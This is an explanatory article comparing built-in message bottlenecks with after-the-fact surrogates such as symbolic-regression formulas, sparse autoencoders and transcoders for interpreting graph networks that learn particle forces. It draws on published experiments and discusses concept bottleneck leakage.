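# Can surrogate components give unconstrained physics networks the guarantees of built-in bottlenecks?

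## What are bottlenecks and surrogates, and what is being compared?

Physicists train neural networks to predict how physical systems behave, such as how planets orbit, how air flows round a wing, or how the weather will change over the next week. A neural network is a large function with adjustable numerical weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's predictions come close to a stock of examples, but it does not require the network to use quantities a physicist would recognise, such as force or energy. One way to get such quantities is to build the network with a bottleneck, a narrow channel that specified information has to pass through on its way to the output. A physicist can then read the information in the channel. The other way is to start with an unconstrained network, which is trained only for accuracy and has no channel forced to be small or readable. After training,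 researchers fit a surrogate to part of the network. The surrogate is a simpler component that imitates that part and is easier to read.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinction between models that are interpretable from the start and black boxes that need additional tools. Both approaches have a future. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) expect after-the-fact analysis to stay important for some time, because deployed systems still have conventional architectures not designed to be interpretable.

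### A network that predicts accelerations

Take a handful of particles that attract one another by gravity. A network receives the position, velocity and mass of each particle and has to return each particle's acceleration. Newton's laws give the right answer:

aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ fᵢⱼ, where fᵢⱼ has size G mᵢmⱼ/r² and points from particle i towards particle j.

Here r is the distance between the two particles and G is the gravitational constant. A particle's acceleration is the sum of the pairwise forces on it, divided by its mass.

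The simplest network for this job takes all the numbers as one long list and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear rule, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero (a "ReLU"). The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. A layer with 300 units produces a vector of 300 activations, none of them labeled.

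A graph network has more structure. It treats the particles as objects and computes something for each interacting pair. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks on simulated particles in this way. A first small network, the edge model, takes the states of a receiving particle i and a sending particle j and returns a vector called a message. The graph network sums the messages arriving at particle i, component by component. A second small network, the node model, takes particle i's own state together with that sum and returns the predicted acceleration:

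messageᵢⱼ = edge(stateᵢ, stateⱼ)
accelerationᵢ = node(stateᵢ, Σⱼ messageᵢⱼ)

In Newtonian terms, the message corresponds to a force, the sum to the net force, and the node model to division by mass. But Cranmer and colleagues caution that this comparison is only explanatory. Both small networks are arbitrary learned functions, and in the standard version of their model each message has 100 components, whereas a force in a plane has two. Training compares only the final accelerations with the true ones, so it doesn't specify what the 100 components represent.

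### Storing a variable and using it

Finding the total energy of the particles inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Under gravity, for example, doubling every particle's velocity quadruples the kinetic energy, and so changes the total energy, but leaves every acceleration the same. Suppose that training a network to predict these accelerations happens to leave one unit whose activation equals the total energy, and that every weight leading out of this unit is zero. The exact energy could then be read from the unit, even though it has no effect on the output.

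In such a case energy is a decodable variable, meaning that it can be computed from the network's activations, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers usually find decodable variables with a probe, a simple function (most often linear) fitted to predict the variable from the activations. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, count a variable as decodable when a linear probe's R², the share of the variable's variation that the probe accounts for, is close to 1 on held-out data. The probe has to be simple because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a sufficiently flexible one can itself construct the variable from the activations, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

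Causal use is a stronger property. A network uses a variable causally if its output depends on its internal representation of that variable, so that changing the representation changes the output accordingly. Yonatan Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that early work with probes largely took this property for granted. To test for it one has to intervene. Changing an internal feature or direction during a run, in order to see how the output responds, goes by the name of steering, and Liao and Cao use a version of it that is easy to state. Let h(s) be the activation vector for a state s, and let u be the direction, of length one, along which the probe reads the energy. Pick a second state s′ as a donor and replace the first state's component along u with the donor's:

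h_new = h(s) + u [u·h(s′) − u·h(s)]

The experimenter then runs the rest of the network from h_new and records how far the output moves. The result of the test is the correlation, over many pairs of states, between the change in output and the difference in energy. A value near 0 suggests that the network does not use the component along u, and a value near 1 suggests that it does. For a network predicting the next state of a pendulum, Liao and Cao could decode energy with an R² of 1.00 but measured a correlation of −0.01. The full current state already determines the next one, so a network that has the state does not also need the energy.

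The test can miss a variable that the network uses, because the network may hold several copies of it in different directions and can still use the others when one is overwritten. A null result from a single direction is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one, though the pendulum result held when Liao and Cao overwrote as many as 16 directions together. The test can also give a false positive when a variable is linear in the output, as momentum is when the output includes velocities. Editing such a variable shifts the output as a matter of algebra, which can be mistaken for evidence that the network uses the variable.

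### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck shrinks the graph network's message from 100 components to two for motion in a plane, or three for motion in space. Any information about the other particles that the network uses in its prediction for particle i must then pass through those two or three summed numbers. The node model still receives particle i's own position, velocity and mass directly. If the network predicts accurately, and the node model meets some further conditions, these numbers must be linear combinations of the components of the force. However, the designer must know the right width in advance or find it during training. Cranmer and colleagues also tried a softer constraint, keeping all 100 components and adding a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. Networks trained with such a penalty fall between bottlenecked and unconstrained ones.

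### Formulas, dictionaries and replacement layers

The surrogate closest to how physicists usually work is a formula. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits given inputs and outputs. To apply it to the edge model, researchers run the trained network on sample data and record the edge model's inputs (the two masses, the particles' separation along each axis, and the distance between them) and outputs. They then fit a separate formula to each component of the message they want to explain. These formulas are fitted to the network's own messages, not to forces measured in the simulation.

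*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) builds on PySR, a program that searches for formulas by a kind of artificial selection. PySR keeps several populations of candidate formulas. It draws a few candidates at random, usually picks the fittest, and alters a copy of it by changing an operator, adding or deleting a term, or swapping a piece with another candidate. Fitness combines accuracy with brevity, which is measured by the number of nodes when the formula is written as a tree. For example, m·x has three nodes, one for each variable and one for the multiplication sign. From time to time, the program simplifies its candidates and tunes their constants. It returns the most accurate formula it found at each length, and by default recommends the one with the highest score, defined as the drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. If two extra nodes halve the error, the score is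 (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. A different weighting of brevity could lead to a different choice from the same list.

Fitting parts of a network can require a much smaller search than fitting the raw data, as Cranmer and colleagues calculate. If the right law combines two unknown functions, each with a billion candidates, a joint search faces 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has learned the two functions as separate components, two searches of a billion candidates each are enough.

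A sparse autoencoder takes in an activation vector, is fitted to that same vector, and returns an approximate copy of it. The interest lies in the intermediate step. The autoencoder rewrites the vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: an encoder computes a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to give the copy ĥ. In the standard form that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises

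‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zₖ|

where the first term punishes bad copies, the second punishes the use of many features, and λ sets the exchange rate between them. The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. The dictionary normally has several times more directions than the vector has components; a layer of 300 units might get a dictionary of 2,400. The reason is a hypothesis called superposition, according to which networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions by letting the features share units. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. In the particle network one feature might turn out to be active whenever two particles pass close to each other. "Close encounter" would then be a label that a person attached after looking at examples, and the tests for causal use would still lie ahead.

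An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network and leaves out how the network computed them. A transcoder addresses the computation. It is a sparse layer that takes in a network layer's input, is fitted to the layer's output, and returns a prediction of that output, so that it can replace the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method for language models, and their transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder only in the training target. With x for the input and TC(x) for the transcoder's prediction, the loss is

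‖layer(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ|zₖ|

In the graph network, a transcoder could replace one hidden layer of the edge model. A variant, the cross-layer transcoder, lets a feature computed at one layer contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

A transcoder has the same input and output as the layer it imitates, so one can swap it in and run the whole network. The result is a hybrid model, a network in which a surrogate replaces an original component. Dunefsky and colleagues make this swap and measure how the hybrid's prediction loss compares with the original model's. Formulas can be swapped in the same way, and Tan and colleagues wrote their software partly to make this routine.

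### Truth, outputs and mechanism

A good fit between a surrogate and "the physics" can mean three things. The surrogate may match the physical truth, which is the law that governs the particles. It may match the network's outputs; output fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with those of the component or network it imitates. Or it may match the network's mechanism, which is the intermediate quantities and steps that produce its outputs. A surrogate has mechanistic faithfulness if it not only matches the original's outputs but also computes them in the same way. The running example is simple enough to distinguish all three.

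Two graph networks can both predict gravity perfectly but compute it differently. In network A, the message is the force, G mᵢmⱼ/r², and the node model divides the sum of messages by mᵢ. In network B, the message is already an acceleration, G mⱼ/r², and the node model passes the sum along unchanged. Tan and colleagues point out that the two arrangements are mathematically equivalent, so comparing predictions can't distinguish them. Changing an input to the node model can. If the receiving particle has mass 2, the sender has mass 3, and both r and G are 1, network A sends a message of 6 and divides it by 2, while network B sends a message of 3. If the receiver's mass is then changed from 2 to 4 in the node model while the message is held fixed, network A's prediction falls from 3 to 1.5 and network B's stays at 3. Someone who used A as a surrogate for B would have the right physics and match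 B's outputs exactly, but would be wrong about whether B computes forces.

The true law and the network can also differ. Along any straight line through its inputs, a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, and beyond the training data it extends the last segment. Suppose that the training data contain no pair closer than distance 1, and that below this distance the network's prediction continues along the tangent to 1/r². At distance 0.1 the true attraction is 100, but the network predicts 2.8. A symbolic regression run only on the training range could well return 1/r², since that formula is short and fits well there. It would be the correct law but a wrong description of the network at shorter distances. Some procedures deliberately favor the law over the network. Cranmer and colleagues, for example, put their formulas into the model and then refit the constants to the simulation data.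 This is sensible if the goal is to find the law, but it weakens the formula's link to the network.

The reverse also happens. If every particle in the training data has mass 1, a network can leave out mass and still predict every training example. A surrogate could faithfully copy this network's outputs and mechanism and still be wrong about the neighbours of a particle of mass 2, which accelerate towards it at twice the rate the network predicts. Tan and colleagues cite a real case in which networks trained on planetary orbits predicted well but did not recover Newtonian gravitation.

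A formula with a dozen symbols cannot reproduce the arithmetic of several hundred units, so "in the same way" here refers to the intermediate variables. The force in the formula should correspond to something in the network, and changing one should have the same effect as changing the other. Barez and colleagues suggest testing this by treating the surrogate as a simplified causal model of the network and making matched interventions on both.

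A bottleneck restricts the network itself, so a statement about what passes through the channel is also a statement about the network that makes the predictions. A surrogate is a separate object. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation drawn from a replacement model primarily explains the replacement, and holds for the original only if the replacement is faithful. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem and list it among the field's open questions. For the particle network, the question is what evidence about a formula, a dictionary or a replacement layer could show that the original 100-component messages carry a force on which the predictions depend, and whether that evidence can ever be as strong as the evidence from limiting the messages to two components.

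## What does a built-in bottleneck guarantee?

A bottleneck's guarantee comes from the wiring of the network. If every path from the input x to the output y passes through the numbers z in the channel, the network computes z = e(x) and then y = g(z) for some functions e and g, so y depends on x only through z. Two inputs that produce the same z must produce the same y, and overwriting z during a run completely determines the output. The guarantee doesn't depend on data, so it holds for inputs far outside the training set and even for a network with random weights.

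The guarantee does not determine what z means. A designer can label a channel "force", but training may put anything there that helps g predict. The guarantee also does not ensure that g uses every coordinate of z, so one of them could hold a decodable variable that has no effect on the output.

What a bottleneck guarantees depends largely on its width. Even in the standard graph network, with its 100 message components, other particles can affect the prediction for particle i only through the summed message. In the simulations that Tan and colleagues use, each particle has three neighbours and six numbers of its own (two for position, two for velocity, a charge and a mass). A message with 100 components can hold all 18 numbers needed to describe the neighbours, so knowing that the prediction passes through it rules out almost nothing. A message with two components cannot hold them all, because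 a ReLU network is a continuous function, and no continuous function can pack three independent numbers into two without sometimes giving different inputs the same code. One real number can in principle store two others by interleaving their digits, but that encoding is not continuous.

### Why the messages should be forces

Cranmer and colleagues argue that if the message channel has the right width, an accurate network must send forces, up to a linear transformation. For a network that models motion in a plane, with the receiving particle's state held fixed, N(w) denotes the node model's output when the summed message is w. The derivation ignores mass, so acceleration equals net force. The true forces from the neighbours are f₁, f₂, …, and the messages are w₁, w₂, ….

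1. Suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of neighbours. Then N(w₁ + w₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + ….
2. This includes the case of a single neighbour, so N(w₁) = f₁, N(w₂) = f₂, and so on.
3. Putting these into the first equation gives N(w₁ + w₂ + …) = N(w₁) + N(w₂) + …. A continuous function with this property is linear, which means that N multiplies the message by a fixed table of numbers.
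4. If N is invertible, then w₁ = N⁻¹(f₁), and each message is a linear transformation of the corresponding force.

The size of the message matters only in the last step. When messages and forces both have two components, N is invertible as long as the forces can point in any direction, because its outputs must then cover the whole plane. When messages have 100 components and forces have two, N can't be invertible. It ignores 98 independent directions of the message, and whatever the edge model puts in those directions has no effect on the predictions. So on the same assumptions, a wide message would also contain the force, and the node model would extract it, but a physicist looking at the individual components might not find it.

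No trained network meets the assumption of perfect prediction. On the 1/r² simulations, the bottlenecked network of Tan and colleagues has a mean error of about 25, against a standard deviation of about 314 in the accelerations. For springs, the mean error is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 7.5. If the error were small everywhere, N would have to be close to linear. But training reduces the average error, which can be small even when predictions for rare close encounters are badly wrong.

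The assumption about single neighbours is less well supported. The simulations contain four particles in Tan and colleagues' work and four or eight in the original, so every particle has three or seven neighbours. Step 2 concerns how the network would behave with one neighbour, which the training data do not determine.

Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019) gave an earlier version of the argument in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, calling it a "non-rigorous proof-like demonstration". With wide messages, they noted, a network could "cheat": the edge model can forward each neighbour's properties and leave the node model to compute the forces, which may fail as soon as a neighbour is added. They trained networks with messages of different sizes on four or six bodies in three dimensions, then changed the number of bodies. As bodies were added, error rose sharply in networks with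 more than three message components, while networks with two or three did better. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that narrow channels push the force calculation into the messages. They acknowledged that a network could still cheat with an elaborate code even when the message has exactly the dimension of the force.

### What the receiver's own state lets through

The node model receives particle i's own state, vᵢ, without it going through the channel. Cranmer and colleagues allow for this when they call the node model linear "conditioned on" vᵢ, but the condition matters because the linear map can change with vᵢ. The network can therefore encode the force differently for each receiver state, and the node model can always decode it because it also receives vᵢ.

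A fixed number of neighbours adds another freedom. If particle i always has n neighbours, each message can take the form

wᵢⱼ = B(vᵢ) fᵢⱼ + h(vᵢ)

where B(vᵢ) is any invertible table of numbers that depends on the receiver's state, and h is any function of that state at all. The node model recovers the right answer from

accelerationᵢ = (1/mᵢ) B(vᵢ)⁻¹ [Σⱼ wᵢⱼ − n h(vᵢ)].

For example, suppose that particles move along a line, that the receiver has mass 1 and speed 5, and that its three neighbours exert forces of 2, −1 and 4. Let B be 1 and let h be the speed. The messages are then 7, 4 and 9, which add up to 20. The node model has the speed as an input, so it can subtract 3 × 5 and get the correct net force of 5. Every prediction is perfect, but no message equals the force that its neighbour exerts. If these messages were plotted against the forces for receivers of many different speeds,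 the points would be scattered instead of forming the straight line that the derivation predicts.

If the number of neighbours varies, the node model can no longer determine how many copies of h to subtract. A network trained on a limited range of neighbour counts could still make h so large that the node model can compute the number from the size of the sum. The derivation rules this out only by assuming that the network is accurate for every number of neighbours.

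If prediction is exact, though, the messages have no further freedom. Replacing one neighbour with another while keeping the rest fixed changes the net force by the difference between the two neighbours' forces, and the summed message by the difference between their messages. Neither change depends on the other neighbours. For a given receiver state, equal differences between messages therefore mean equal differences between forces, so the messages are still linear in the forces, apart from an offset.

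Trained networks do not seem to use this freedom much. The formulas Cranmer and colleagues expect include a constant offset, the simplest possible h, and the fitted offset is small in the examples they print. They also recovered the right form of force law from the bottlenecked network in all eight systems they tabulate. These results reflect how the networks happened to train, since the architecture would have permitted something much less legible.

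### Force or acceleration

One departure from the expected code does show up, and it involves mass. The gravitational force on particle 1 from particle 2 is proportional to m₁m₂, but the formulas recovered from the messages contain m₂ and not m₁. For a 1/r² law in three dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues obtained

w ≈ (0.021 m₂Δx − 0.077 m₂Δy)/r³

from a bottlenecked network. This is a component of the acceleration, as in the earlier example of a network whose messages are already accelerations. In the notation above, B(vᵢ) is 1/mᵢ. Tan and colleagues find the same gap in their 1/r and 1/r² formulas and list it as a limitation of the method. The 2019 paper glosses over it by describing m₂r̂/r as the true force.

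The other force laws suggest why this happens. Forces between charges or between the ends of a spring don't depend on mass, so the acceleration would carry a factor of 1/m₁. Tan and colleagues' formulas for these systems contain no masses, so the messages are forces. In each of these systems, including gravity, the edge model sends the quantity that doesn't depend on the receiver's mass, probably because it is easier to learn. To send forces under gravity, one small network would have to multiply by m₁ and the next would have to divide by it. The training objective compares accelerations, so it doesn't reward these extra steps.

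A designer can remove the ambiguity by building in more physics. *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions* (Han, Kammer and Fink, 2022) keeps a learned edge model but uses a deterministic operator based on Newton's second law in the node part. Han and colleagues argue that the interactions extracted from ordinary graph networks don't correspond to the real forces or potentials because the design constrains the output space too little. If the node part can only add up the messages and divide by the receiver's mass, it can't decode a different representation of the force or subtract an offset. If predictions are also exact, the differences between messages and forces must add up to zero for every possible set of neighbours. Since each difference depends only on a single pair, it must be zero, so each message equals the force in the right units. This approach requires the designer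 to know Newton's second law beforehand.

### A channel for energy

Cranmer and colleagues also built a network whose channel is meant to carry energy, the flattened Hamiltonian graph network. In Hamiltonian mechanics a single function H, the total energy written in terms of positions q and momenta p, determines all motion: each position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and each momentum at the rate −∂H/∂q. The network computes

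H = Σ H_self(particle i) + Σ H_pair(particle i, particle j)

where H_self and H_pair are small networks that each return one number. An ordinary Hamiltonian graph network would add up long vectors and turn them into an energy at the end. Here the program adds the single numbers directly and differentiates the total to get the motion, so there is no learned decoder after the sum.

The motion depends on the slope of H_pair, not its value, so one number per pair is not necessarily a tighter channel than two. Two pairs of particles with the same separation, one arranged horizontally and the other vertically, have the same energy but forces in different directions. So if z is the value of H_pair, equal z does not guarantee equal y. The architecture does guarantee that one particle can influence another only through the way H_pair changes as the two move.

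Differentiation also makes part of H_pair irrelevant. For charged particles, symbolic regression returned

H_pair ≈ 0.0019 q₁q₂/r − 0.0112 − 0.00143 q₁ − 0.00112 q₁q₂

where q₁ and q₂ now stand for the charges. The first term has the form of the electrostatic potential. The other three depend only on fixed properties of the particles, vanish on differentiation and have no effect on any prediction. Cranmer and colleagues point out that a linear fit to the true energy can't verify such a network, because the network is free to add any function of charges and masses, and that one has to recover the whole formula to see which part matters.

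H_pair can also include energy that belongs in H_self. With four particles, a network could leave each particle's kinetic energy out of H_self and add a third of it to each of the three pair terms in which that particle is the receiver, without changing the total. The added term is another case of h(vᵢ). Cranmer and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on the size of H_pair, which makes the intended split more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

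### Channels with labels

In both physics designs, training decides what the channel carries. An apparently safer alternative is to train the channel on labelled examples of the variable it is supposed to hold, which research on images has tried on a large scale. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts chosen by people, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the species from those predictions. A user can correct a wrong concept and watch the species prediction change, although the correction changes only a value inside the model, not the actual bird.

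*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. Suppose the score for "black wings" is 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A reader would take both as yes, but the rest of the network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. The formal guarantee still holds because everything passes through z, but the concept labels don't describe everything z contains.

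To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some factors out of the concept labels and calculated how much of the uncertainty about them the representation removed, beyond what the concepts already explained. In one set of images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the labelled concepts did not include its horizontal position, which is related to shape in that task. An ordinary network removed 35.0% of the uncertainty about horizontal position, and a concept bottleneck model removed 28.1%. The concept bottleneck model also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about vertical position, which is irrelevant to the task.

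The proposed remedy is an extra training term that penalises any information in a component that the component's concept can't predict. At the term's strongest setting, both leaks fell to 0.0%, but accuracy at naming the shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, because nearly all of the model's success had depended on information that the labels left out. On photographs of birds, the term only reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

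The bottleneck is less restrictive for the particle networks. In Cranmer and colleagues' simulations, the bottlenecked network's test error was never more than 16% above the standard network's, and was often below it. The net force and the receiver's own state together determine the acceleration. A few dozen attributes of a bird leave out some of the information that identifies its species, so training rewards leaks. Physicists who put a channel into a weather model without knowing which variables would be complete would be closer to the bird researchers' position.

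In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that concept lists are almost always incomplete and that a model needs some leakage to be accurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a model trained to avoid leaks identified 47.6% of birds correctly. Another model, which had 500 extra unlabelled units alongside the concepts, reached 73.3%. Its training also penalised errors made when every concept is set to its true value. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two leak-free models trained from different random starts. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the unlabelled part holds whatever the concepts miss and each concept's information stays in its own component.

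This is a reasonable case for building such models, but they no longer have an exclusive channel, and more recent work shows that this loss matters. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large damage to the predictions, even when the condition on each concept's own information holds exactly and the condition on the unlabelled part is arbitrarily close to holding. This happens because the last part of the network has learned to use concept scores and unlabelled units in the combinations that normally occur together. A correction changes the score but not the unlabelled units, which creates a combination that the network may never have been trained on.

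Verghese and colleagues also measured the damage on bird photographs by correcting 50 concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 concepts did no harm on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. The best available remedy is a further training term that penalises any single correction that raises the error. It reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and the average worst-case damage by 92.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

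A low leakage score doesn't show that a model predicts the answer from its concepts, so the architecture must be checked too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts contain than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scores 0.052 and an energy-based variant only 0.002. The energy-based model scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

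### What a surrogate would have to match

The meaning of z has to come from further tests, with a bottleneck as much as with a surrogate. Three other things come with the bottleneck's architecture, and a surrogate fitted to part of an unconstrained network would have to secure them by other means:

1. Exclusivity of the channel. The network's output must depend on the specified information only through the variable that the surrogate identifies, with no second copy elsewhere and no route around it.
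2. Validity on every input. The wiring of a bottleneck is the same for inputs that nobody has tried, whereas researchers fit and check a surrogate on a sample.
3. No unexplained remainder. A two-component message consists of its two components and nothing else. A surrogate for a 100-component message must leave no reconstruction error that can affect the output.

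## Can a formula be read out of a physics network that was trained without a bottleneck?

Two studies have tested this directly. Cranmer and colleagues in 2020 and Tan and colleagues in 2026 each trained several versions of a graph network on the same simulated particles, changing only how training treated the messages, and then searched every version for the force law.

### Five versions of one network

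The standard version has 100-component messages and is the unconstrained network in this comparison, though it still has more structure than most large physics models. The bottleneck version's messages have two or three components.

The L1 version keeps all 100 components but penalises their size by adding 0.01 times the average absolute size of the messages to the prediction error that training minimises. This can work very well. When Cranmer and colleagues trained such a network on simulated clumps of dark matter, one message component kept a standard deviation of about 10⁻² and the other 99 fell below 10⁻⁸.

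The KL version (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) adds noise. For each component the edge model returns a mean μ and a variance σ², and during training the program draws the actual message at random from that normal distribution. Each component adds

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ²)

to the penalty. This is smallest when μ is always 0 and σ always 1, in which case the component is pure noise and carries no information about the particles.

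Tan and colleagues added a pruning version. During training, their software passes 10,240 validation examples through the edge model, finds the message components that vary least, and sets them to zero. The number of remaining components falls from 100 to two by the time training is 65% complete. From then on, the node model receives two numbers and 98 zeros, so the finished network has a true bottleneck.

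They count it as an advantage of pruning that nobody has to know the system's dimension beforehand. But in SymTorch's *Pruning Demo*, a software tutorial, the user sets the final width before training starts. The demo's network has five inputs, x₀ to x₄, and learns the function 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄ while pruning reduces the outputs of its first part from 32 to two. One output would have been enough, since the first part could compute the whole function and pass on the result. Two remain because the user chose that number, and their fitted formulas, roughly −9.2x₀² + (x₀ + 3.8) sin x₄ and 9.1x₀² − 5.0 sin x₄, each mix both terms. A researcher could look for the right width by pruning to several targets and checking where the error starts to rise, but the same procedure would work with ordinary bottlenecks.

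### Similar accuracy, different messages

Cranmer and colleagues first measured how closely the messages track the true forces. In each network they took the two or three most prominent components, meaning those with the highest variance (or, in the KL version, the highest divergence). They fitted each one as a linear combination of the components of the true force. These are the R² values:

| Simulation | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
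|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r force, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r force, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r² force, 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r² force, 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

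The bottleneck network's messages are close to linear in the force in every simulation, while the standard network's prominent components are almost unrelated to the force. The version with an L1 penalty does about as well as the bottleneck on six simulations but fails completely on the two with charges. This failure does not show up in its prediction error, which for charges in three dimensions was the lowest of the four versions, at 0.94 compared with 0.99 for the bottleneck and 1.2 for the standard network. A penalty evidently makes readable messages more likely but does not guarantee them.

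The formula search produced a similar ranking. It recovered the force law from the standard network in none of the eight simulations, from the KL version in four, from the L1 version in six and from the bottleneck in all eight.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with slightly deeper networks, for four particles moving in a plane. They fitted formulas to two message components in each network, while the earlier study fitted one. Each cell below gives the mean absolute error on test data, followed by how many of the two formulas had the correct form.

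| Force law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges | 18.20; 0 | 19.12; 2 | 18.06; 1 | 39.80; 0 | 19.40; 2 |
| 1/r | 0.26; 1 | 0.25; 2 | 0.32; 2 | 15.40; 0 | 0.28; 2 |
| 1/r² | 24.07; 1 | 25.25; 2 | 21.67; 1 | 57.80; 2 | 23.77; 2 |
| Springs | 0.24; 2 | 0.16; 2 | 0.20; 2 | 7.29; 2 | 0.23; 2 |
| Correct formulas | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

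All the networks except the KL version have nearly the same error. For charges, the errors of the standard and bottleneck networks differ by less than one unit, while the accelerations have a standard deviation of almost 240. The predictions alone therefore don't reveal which network has readable messages.

Half marks is a generous score for the standard network, though, because only one of its four successes, for the 1/r force, has no caveat. The formula for the 1/r² force contains just one of the two coordinate separations, Δx or Δy. For springs, both formulas have the right shape but contain only Δy. Yet the spring network's mean error is 0.24 against a standard deviation of 7.5, so it must also be predicting horizontal accelerations. The horizontal force must therefore reach the node model in some way that the two formulas leave out.

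The standard network did not yield a pair of correct formulas covering both directions in any of the four systems, which is close to the 2020 result of zero out of eight. The bottleneck and pruned networks each yielded such a pair in all four. Their results also have footnotes, but harmless ones. For charges, for example, one bottleneck component contains Δx and the other Δy, which together make a complete force.

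Both tables give a single result for each combination of version and force law, with no spread over repeated training runs, so six successes against four is weak evidence of a difference. The gap between the standard network and the bottleneck is much better supported because it appears in both studies and under every force law. The KL network for springs is unusual in that both its formulas are correct, but its error of 7.29 is nearly as large as the standard deviation of the accelerations. A correct law in the messages therefore doesn't show that the network predicts well.

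### How the search settles on a formula

Whether a network counts as a success depends partly on which formula the search recommends. PySR recommends the formula with the highest score, which for formula j on its list is

score_j = −ln(loss_j / loss_{j−1}) / (complexity_j − complexity_{j−1})

where the loss is the mean absolute difference between the formula and the message component. The following rows come from Tan and colleagues' list for one component of the pruned network under the 1/r² force. The formulas omit overall factors and added constants.

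| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx/r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx/r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Increasing the complexity from 16 to 18 multiplies the loss by 0.0128/0.0260, or 0.49. The negative logarithm of that is 0.71, and dividing by the two extra symbols gives a score of 0.35. Increasing the complexity to 20 hardly reduces the loss, so the score drops to 0.01. The rule therefore stops at the formula of complexity 18, which has the form of the acceleration due to particle 2.

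The rule only narrowly selected the right formula. Had the loss at complexity 16 been 0.0256 instead of 0.0260, the rule would have chosen the formula at that complexity, which has twice the error of the next one. The chosen formula is also inexact, since its loss is still 14% of the 0.0888 that a plain constant gives on this component. A success in the table therefore means only that the formula has the right form, even if it doesn't reproduce the message exactly.

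The rule can also drop a term that is clearly present. For a bottlenecked network under the 1/r² force in two dimensions, Cranmer and colleagues' list of formulas includes −142m₂Δy/r³, with a loss of 160. A longer formula, (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³, cuts the loss to 18. Yet the shorter formula scores higher, 0.44 against 0.42, because each score measures only the improvement over the previous formula on the list. So the horizontal force missing from the standard spring network's formulas could be in the other 98 components, or could be a small term that the search discarded.

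### What a failed search leaves open

Failing to find a force law in the standard network's messages does not show that the network computes no forces. The two studies looked at one to three components out of 100, and a force spread over many components could escape them altogether. Suppose that particles move along a line and that the two most prominent message components are

w₁ = f + 10s and w₂ = 10s

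where f is the force from the neighbour and s is an unrelated property of that neighbour, such as its speed, with the same variance as f. The force accounts for 1/101 of the variance of w₁, an R² of about 0.01, and for none of the variance of w₂. But the node model can subtract one sum from the other:

Σw₁ − Σw₂ = Σf

The network then has the exact net force and can base every prediction on it. The published test would still return values as low as those for the real standard networks, even though this network uses the force causally.

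Choosing components by their variance adds to the problem. SymTorch's tutorial defines important components as those the model uses most to predict the output, but ranks them by standard deviation, which doesn't measure use. Because the edge model ends with a weight matrix and the node model begins with one, multiplying a component by 1,000 and dividing the node model's weights for it by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, but can move the component to the top of the ranking. An L1 penalty discourages such inflation, so variance reflects use better than it does in the standard network, where almost nothing connects the two.

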